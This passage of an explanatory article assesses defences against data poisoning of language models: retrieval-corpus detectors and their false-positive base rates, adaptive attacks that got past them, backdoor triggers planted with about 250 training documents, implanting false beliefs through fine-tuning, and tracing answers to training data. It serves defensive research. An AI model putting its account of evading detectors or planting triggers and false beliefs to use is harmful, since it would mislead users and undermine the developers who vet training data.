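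It did better on a collection of 40 secure-coding rules, where it caught 58% of swapped values. The team suggests this was because a changed identifier or value contradicted other rules in the collection. But only 29% of its flags were correct. The published percentages correspond to flagging 7 of 12 altered samples and 17 of 68 sound ones, a false positive rate of 25%.

The numerical checks from meta-science might catch some of these changes. None of these studies tried them, but the arithmetic behind the checks shows where they could work. The next table assumes that a forger changes one value at random and leaves the rest alone.

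| Changed value | Check | Chance of catching it | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating from 28 people | GRIM | 72% | Psychology papers, small surveys |
| One-decimal percentage of 200 people | GRIM for percentages | 80% | Polls, medical papers |
| Percentage printed beside its count | Division | Nearly 100% | Medical abstracts |
| p-value printed beside its test statistic | statcheck | High, if the software can read the format | Psychology papers |
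| Dose, date, price or name on its own | None | 0% | Most web pages |

Suppose an abstract reports that 54 of 120 patients (45%) recovered on a drug and 36 of 120 (30%) on a placebo, a ratio of 1.5. If a forger changes 45% to 65%, the percentage no longer matches the count of 54. If the forger also changes 54 to 78, the ratio should be 2.2 instead of 1.5. A consistency check won't detect the forgery if the forger changes all three numbers so that they agree.

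Statistical tests for fraud and publication bias would probably have caught almost nothing in the TruthfulQA test, because each document is just a question and an answer of 20–30 words in total and seldom contains two related numbers.

To check a single dose or date, the operator needs another copy of the document. Software that detects near-copies could pair the altered version with the original and list the differences, and a single changed number in otherwise identical text would deserve a human check. An honest correction looks the same, so the checker would have to ask the publisher which version is current. A stored hash of the original will reveal whether a forger has edited a document already in the corpus, but it can't help if the document was false when it was added.

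### Why a detector works in one corpus and fails in another

Outlier scores measure how far a document is from the other documents in a collection, so they depend on the collection. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) compared four detectors on 96,561 Wikipedia articles and 67,941 posts from a computer security forum. The planted documents were about breaking into computer systems. The table gives F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

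| Detector | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Distance from the average vector | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Clustering of documents retrieved together | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Retrieval for sensitive questions | 0.632 | 0.171 |

Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are rare in an encyclopaedia but normal on a security forum, so the planted documents stood out only in the encyclopaedia. The last detector did best in both because it ignores wording. It calculates the share of a document's retrievals that come from sensitive questions. To use it, an operator needs search logs and must decide which questions are sensitive.

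Thornton calls these results exploratory, and some of them conflict. According to another table in the paper, the rare-word test caught two-thirds of the forum's planted documents with about 68 false alarms. That would give an F1 score of at least 0.05, not the reported 0.010. The contrast between the corpora makes sense, but the exact ratios deserve little weight.

Kumar and Sahaym ran ten defences on four collections. For some of these defences, the table gives the share of planted documents caught, then the share of sound documents wrongly removed. The last row is a reference test based only on word count.

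| Defence | General | Medical | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0% / 0.5% | 94% / 0% | 0% / 0.5% | 45% / 0% |
| Perplexity gap and similarity to the question | 81% / 7% | 100% / 12% | 85% / 10% | 92% / 11% |
| Clustering | 100% / 15% | 100% / 1% | 99% / 67% | 100% / 15% |
| Word count alone | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% |

In the medical collection, word count alone identified every planted document with no false alarms, because the planted texts were much shorter than the genuine ones. A sophisticated detector's perfect score there therefore doesn't show that it recognises falsehood. The perplexity results also reflect the source of the planted texts. Those in the general collection came from the PoisonedRAG team, while a program generated the others from templates.

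Such accidental cues are common in published tests. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 evaluations and found that at least eight used planted texts that repeated the target question word for word, and five used texts with a cue in their length or repetition. When they removed the repeated question from PoisonedRAG's passages, 93% still reached the search results, but the second filter in the table missed 76% of them, up from 19%. The cancer-paper classifier described earlier has a similar weakness because its controls differed from the mill papers in ways unrelated to fraud.

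Removing a cue can also leave a detector with the wrong threshold. After Kumar and Sahaym removed the length cue from the medical texts, their own detector still scored a random planted document higher than a random genuine one 95% of the time. But at its original threshold, it missed 99% of planted documents. With a new threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it missed 32%. An operator who moves a detector to a new corpus should therefore plant some test documents there and use them to set a new threshold.

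### The base rate in the tests

Planted documents are common in most of these tests. They made up 15% of the samples in the evaluation agent's main run and 23–43% of the texts in the two RAGOrigin shortlists described above. *RAGuard* (2026), a defence that adds a filter after retrieval, used corpora with 5–30% planted documents. At 5%, only 33 of its 1,000 questions had a planted document among the search results.

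Such shares are realistic in the search results for a targeted question, but not across all the questions a system receives. None of these studies measured how often real users' questions retrieve planted documents.

The next table shows the positive predictive value recalculated at lower base rates. An item is a reported error for RAGOrigin, a question for TRACE, an answer for the evaluation agent, and a document for Thornton's detector. For RAGOrigin, the table assumes that the check for innocent errors clears 97% of them and never clears a real attack. The agent raised no false alarms in 85 samples, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, so the table uses 3.5%.

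| Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flags right at 1 in 2 | At 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGOrigin, with its check for innocent errors | 100% | 3% | 97% | 25% | 3% |
| TRACE | 88% | 13% | 87% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Evaluation agent, mixed alterations | 40% | 3.5% | 92% | 10% | 1% |
| Retrieval for sensitive questions, Wikipedia | 67% | 0.01% | Over 99% | 99% | 87% |
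| Retrieval for sensitive questions, forum | 17% | 0.01% | Over 99% | 94% | 63% |

TRACE's test had equal numbers of attacked and clean questions, so about 87% of its flags would have been right. If a forger had targeted only one question in 1,000, less than 1% would have been right. Thornton's detector misses many more attacks but is much more useful as an automatic filter, provided that its false positive rate holds elsewhere. This calculation requires the false positive rate at the threshold the detector used, which 12 of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym reviewed did not report.

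### How the detectors fare against adaptation

Zhang and colleagues designed three attacks to defeat RAGOrigin, their own detector, but the attacks had little effect. On one set of questions, RAGOrigin missed almost none of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the sound ones. This is encouraging, partly because a planted text must be retrieved and influence the answer to do harm, and RAGOrigin measures both. But an outsider might find an attack that the team overlooked.

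Kumar and Sahaym also attacked their own detector, and 97.7% of the adapted documents got past it, so they don't recommend it as a defence.

Thornton's main defence changes the search instead of inspecting documents. Each attack planted a pair of documents. With vector search alone, both reached the top results in 38% of 50 attempts. Adding keyword matching reduced this to zero. But when the attack was adapted to the combined search, both documents reached the results every time.

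Thornton counts an attack as fully successful only if the documents also stay out of the results for most harmless questions. By that measure, the adapted attack succeeded in 20–44% of attempts against the combined search, while the original succeeded in 6% against vector search alone. The adapted attack was tested on a smaller collection, which probably made it easier. Still, the paper's conclusion that combined search makes attacks much harder holds only for forgers who don't adapt.

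Human reviewers also have trouble spotting fluent forgeries. In *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), they flagged 14.7% of fluent planted documents, compared with 56.7% and 83.3% of two cruder kinds. They also flagged 7.3% of sound documents.

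## Finding a few planted documents in training data

A detector in a retrieval system usually checks a shortlist of documents that a search has matched to a question. A developer who screens training data has no question to start from and may have billions of documents to check. How hard it is to find the planted documents depends largely on how few a forger needs.

### A trigger phrase in 250 documents

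The best-known estimate comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. Each planted document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger phrase, then random words, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase.

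The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but failed with 100. The table shows the share of the training text that those 250 documents made up, at about 1,680 tokens each.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Planted share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

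The largest model read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it needed no more planted documents. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller model sizes also made little difference. The number of planted documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the training data.

This result is about a response to a trigger, which is easier to plant than a false belief. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, models adopted a false claim about a well-known fact more often as the share of false text about that fact rose. Hardly any other text mentions a rare trigger phrase, so the 250 planted documents made up almost all the text containing it, and nothing in the corpus contradicted them.

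The experiment also stopped before the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) included the later training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which tested models of up to 4 billion parameters. They planted a harmful action and counted a test prompt as a success if the model performed the action at least once in 32 attempts. With about 500,000 planted documents, the largest model's success rate was 93% for one kind of trigger and 10% for another. With 2,500 documents and the less effective kind of trigger, its success rate was 1.4%, in a single training run. A few thousand documents can therefore have a small effect that survives clean training, but a reliable effect took many more.

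### Planting a false claim

A forger who wants to change an answer usually has to compete with documents that give the correct one. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When planted text made up 0.001% of the training text, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, slightly more than Souly's 250 documents contained. It favoured the promoted company in 64% of comparisons, compared with 53% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the figures fell to 54% and 51%. Planting a hundred times as much text left an effect of about the same size. The study tested mild preferences in small models, so the result may not hold for factual claims in large ones.

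In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset, by adding false medical text written by AI. According to NYU Langone, the team's hospital system, corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Widely used medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models.

In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the length Souly's team used. Larger corpora offer some protection if harm depends on the planted documents' share of the whole corpus. But if it depends on their share of the text about one subject, a forger could do the same damage to an obscure subject with far fewer documents. Churina's results make the second possibility seem more likely, but nobody has tested it at that scale.

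Alber's team also built a defence that checks the model's answers instead of its training data. It compares medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content that poisoned models produced. Its usefulness also depends on how often it flags sound answers. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful and the check wrongly flagged 1% of sound ones, about 8% of the answers it flagged would be harmful. It can't confirm claims that are too new or too obscure to be in the graph.

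Work on deliberately implanting facts gives a better idea of how much text it takes to instill a false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.3, a finished 70-billion-parameter chat model, on AI-written articles, textbook passages and other documents. These all assumed the same false fact, for instance that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They did this separately for 24 facts. The model usually began to answer in line with the false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The main tests used 40,000 documents, which cost about $80 per fact to generate.

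The plausible facts were hard to remove. When the team told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, its answers changed only slightly. Most implanted facts also survived a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, and longer reasoning made almost no difference. Absurd facts were less robust. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this rule in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

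Examining the model's internal activity may not reveal an implanted fact either. Slocum and colleagues trained a classifier to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, but it missed the most plausible falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead searched models' intermediate calculations for words such as "false" and "wrong". In models trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact, these words appeared when the model processed other false statements but not the implanted one. However, those models had become worse at telling real names from invented ones, which might be a detectable side effect.

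These figures don't show how many documents a forger would need in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. In Slocum's experiments, half of the additional training text supported the false fact. A forger on the open web could never reach that share of a whole corpus, and the false documents would be mixed with correct ones.

### The billion-document calculation

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and 250 of them are planted, a base rate of one in 4 million. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 225 planted documents and about a million others, so only about one in 4,400 flagged documents is planted.

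The next table repeats the calculation with false positive rates that researchers measured on scientific papers. It assumes 90% sensitivity in every row.

| Test | False positive rate | Sound documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-paper classifier, on its easier test | 0.9% | 9 million | 0.0025% |
| Detector in the example | 0.1% | 1 million | 0.02% |
| Five or more tortured phrases | 0.015% at most | 150,000 | 0.15% |
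| Search for works that don't exist | 0.0004% per reference | 4,000 | 5% |

The reference check comes closest to being useful, but most web pages have no reference list. The false positive rate would have to be about one in 4.4 million for half of the flags to be correct.

If three detectors as good as the one in the example made independent errors, flagging only the documents that failed all three would leave about 182 planted documents and one sound one. In practice the errors would overlap, because a sound but badly translated page is likely to fail several tests.

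The assumed sensitivity of 90% is also high for fluent text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter that caught between 0% and 2.8% of the planted training examples at a false positive rate below 5%, because most of them were more predictable than the clean ones. Such a filter would probably do much better against Souly's random words, so the attack that needs the fewest documents is one of the easiest to detect. A false claim in ordinary prose may need more documents, but it is harder for such a filter to catch.

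Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. *GradSentry* (2026) detects planted samples from the changes they would make to a model's parameters. Its tests cover only fine-tuning, and applying it to pretraining needs further work.

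Adding human review would not make the detector in the example reliable. At a minute per document, checking a million flagged documents would take one person about eight years of full-time work, which a large company could afford. But if that person made errors at the same rates as the reviewers in *SilentRetrieval*, they would find only 33 of the 225 planted documents and wrongly flag about 73,000 sound ones as planted.

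### When to throw away a million documents

A developer can skip the review and discard everything the detector flags. A million documents are 0.1% of the corpus, and developers already discard far more than that for quality. In Graf's reconstruction of one public filtering process, only about 7% of web pages with ordinary reader comments survived.

Discarding the flagged documents leaves 25 of the 250 planted ones, well below the 100 that failed in Souly's experiment. For 250 to survive, the forger would need to plant about 2,500, or 25,000 if the test had 99% sensitivity. Over-filtering can be worthwhile even when nearly every flag is wrong, because it forces the forger to plant many more documents. This is also why Hu, Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly everything.

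The benefit is less certain if the forger made all the documents the same way. A filter with an average sensitivity of 90% might catch every document in nine batches and none in the tenth.

The harm depends on which million documents the developer loses. Wikipedia makes up about 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training corpus, so removing 0.1% could in principle remove all of Wikipedia. If the false positives are spread evenly across the corpus, losing them will hardly affect the model, but they are more likely to be concentrated in unusual material, such as text in small languages, pages about rare diseases and posts on specialist forums.

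A filter that also removes sound documents can strengthen the false claim. Suppose the corpus has 1,000 sound documents about a rare disease, and 25 planted ones survive the filter. If the filter keeps all the sound documents, planted ones make up 2.4% of the training documents about the disease. If it removes 800 of them, the planted share rises to 11%.

Over-filtering is therefore acceptable for subjects that many other documents cover, and for sources that a developer can replace. Before deleting anything, the developer should count the flags by language, subject and source, and separately handle any subject that would lose much of its text. Graf and colleagues warn that forgers may find it easier to saturate languages with little text online. Deleting sound documents also does the most harm in those languages.

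### Smaller groups to test

Tests of the whole pool fail for a different reason. Suppose 1% of all documents have some suspicious feature, such as a missing author. In a random sample of a billion documents, the count would be about 10 million, with a standard deviation of about 3,100. Adding 250 planted documents with this feature would move the count by 0.08 standard deviations, which is too little to detect. Ordinary month-to-month changes in the web would move it much more. A funnel plot or p-curve would not help either, because most of the documents report no effect sizes or p-values.

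The same 250 documents stand out in a small enough group. If 300 documents in the corpus make a particular claim and 250 of them are planted, 99% of the documents flagged by even the mediocre test described earlier, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, would be planted. Tests for copying and shared origins would also have enough related documents to compare.

The difficulty is knowing which claim to examine. If a developer sorted the documents in a corpus into 10 million groups by claim and tested each group with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Testing only a list of 10,000 important claims, such as those about drug doses and interactions, would raise about ten, which experts could investigate individually. But this would miss planted claims outside the list.

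Investigators can also divide the corpus by source. A website with 250 planted pages out of 1,000 would stand out, so a forger has reason to spread the pages across many sites. Graf and colleagues suggest separating a page's main text from readers' comments, which the page's owner did not write, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. These measures don't require judging whether a statement is true.

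Dates can reveal coordination among planted documents even when they are scattered through the training data. Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of a page from successive web crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. A developer could similarly look for claims that appear in no document before a certain month and in hundreds soon after. Real news produces the same pattern, so the developer would have to check whether the documents have independent origins. A forger could avoid producing this pattern by spreading the documents over several years.

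### Tracing an answer to its training documents

When a model gives a suspicious answer, *training-data attribution* can estimate which documents taught it that answer. Many methods calculate a score of this form for each document d and question q:

score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and the gradient ∇L shows how that error changes with each model parameter. H describes how the training error curves, and its inverse corrects for parameters that affect the error unequally. A high score means that training on the document makes the answer more likely. In a toy model with two parameters and no correction, if the answer's gradient is (2, 1), a document with the gradient (1, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, while one with the gradient (1, −2) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0.

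Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested data attribution methods on made-up facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each one. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters and measured recall, defined as the share of a fact's N documents that appeared among the N highest-ranked. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for one method, TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for another, EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero.

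This is a serious weakness for finding planted text, because a forger will usually repeat the same claim many times. It arises partly from how the methods measure error. If the model gives a word the probability p, the usual gradient is proportional to 1 − p, so a word predicted with 99% confidence has a gradient one hundredth the size it would have without this factor. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore count for very little, and averaging over the whole document dilutes them further.

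Yu and colleagues removed the 1 − p factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised recall from 0.01 to 1.00 for the simplest method they tested, with 50 documents per fact and misleading extra documents. Either change alone raised it only to about 0.3. Removing the factor also helped on an existing benchmark, where the team checked the methods by retraining models.

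The perfect score comes from a pool of about 5,000 documents. In a pool of a billion, a method that ranked only 0.001% of sound documents above the planted ones would put 10,000 sound documents ahead of them. Related facts are also scattered across far more varied text in pretraining data.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. Calculating a document's gradient takes about as much computation as training on it once, so scoring a whole corpus would take about as much as a full training pass. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution, is on average 3.2 times faster than the fastest earlier libraries. This makes larger searches more practical, but a full search must still process every document. Scoring only a shortlist of 100,000 documents from a corpus of a billion would take about a ten-thousandth of the computation.

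Keyword search can produce that shortlist with little compute. It did well throughout Yu's tests, partly because the made-up facts had distinctive names. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) had already compared keyword search with attribution on pretraining data, and Yu and colleagues cite it as a case where keyword search did better than influence methods. A false claim about a common drug would share its keywords with thousands of accurate pages, so attribution would still be useful for ranking the results.

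A high attribution score shows that a document influenced an answer, but a true document can be as influential as a false one. The developer would still have to check the highest-scoring documents for copied text, missing sources and impossible numbers. Tracing also can't begin until someone notices a bad answer. Someone may notice a false medical claim, but a hidden trigger produces no bad answers until someone uses it. Hu's poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

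### The advantage of checking at answer time

In a retrieval system, the search does most of this narrowing. The operator can read the five or ten passages behind an answer, compare their origins and look for contradictions. If one passage in five is planted, 82% of the passages flagged by the mediocre test above are planted, compared with about one in 220,000 of the documents it flags in the billion-document corpus. The operator can also remove a suspicious passage and rerun the question in seconds. Removing a document from a training corpus doesn't change a model already trained on it, and retraining without that document could cost millions of dollars.

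Defenders have one advantage when the attack targets training data. Anthropic points out that the attacker must choose the planted documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. The defender can therefore use a test that did not exist when the attacker wrote the documents. By contrast, someone attacking a live search system can watch which pages it cites and revise them.

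A system can also use retrieval to check a claim that a model makes from memory. Before showing the answer, it can search for documents that support the claim, group them by origin and test each group. These may not be the documents the model learned from, and the search results may contain planted pages too. But the system can still warn the user that a claim is poorly supported without identifying the training documents behind it.
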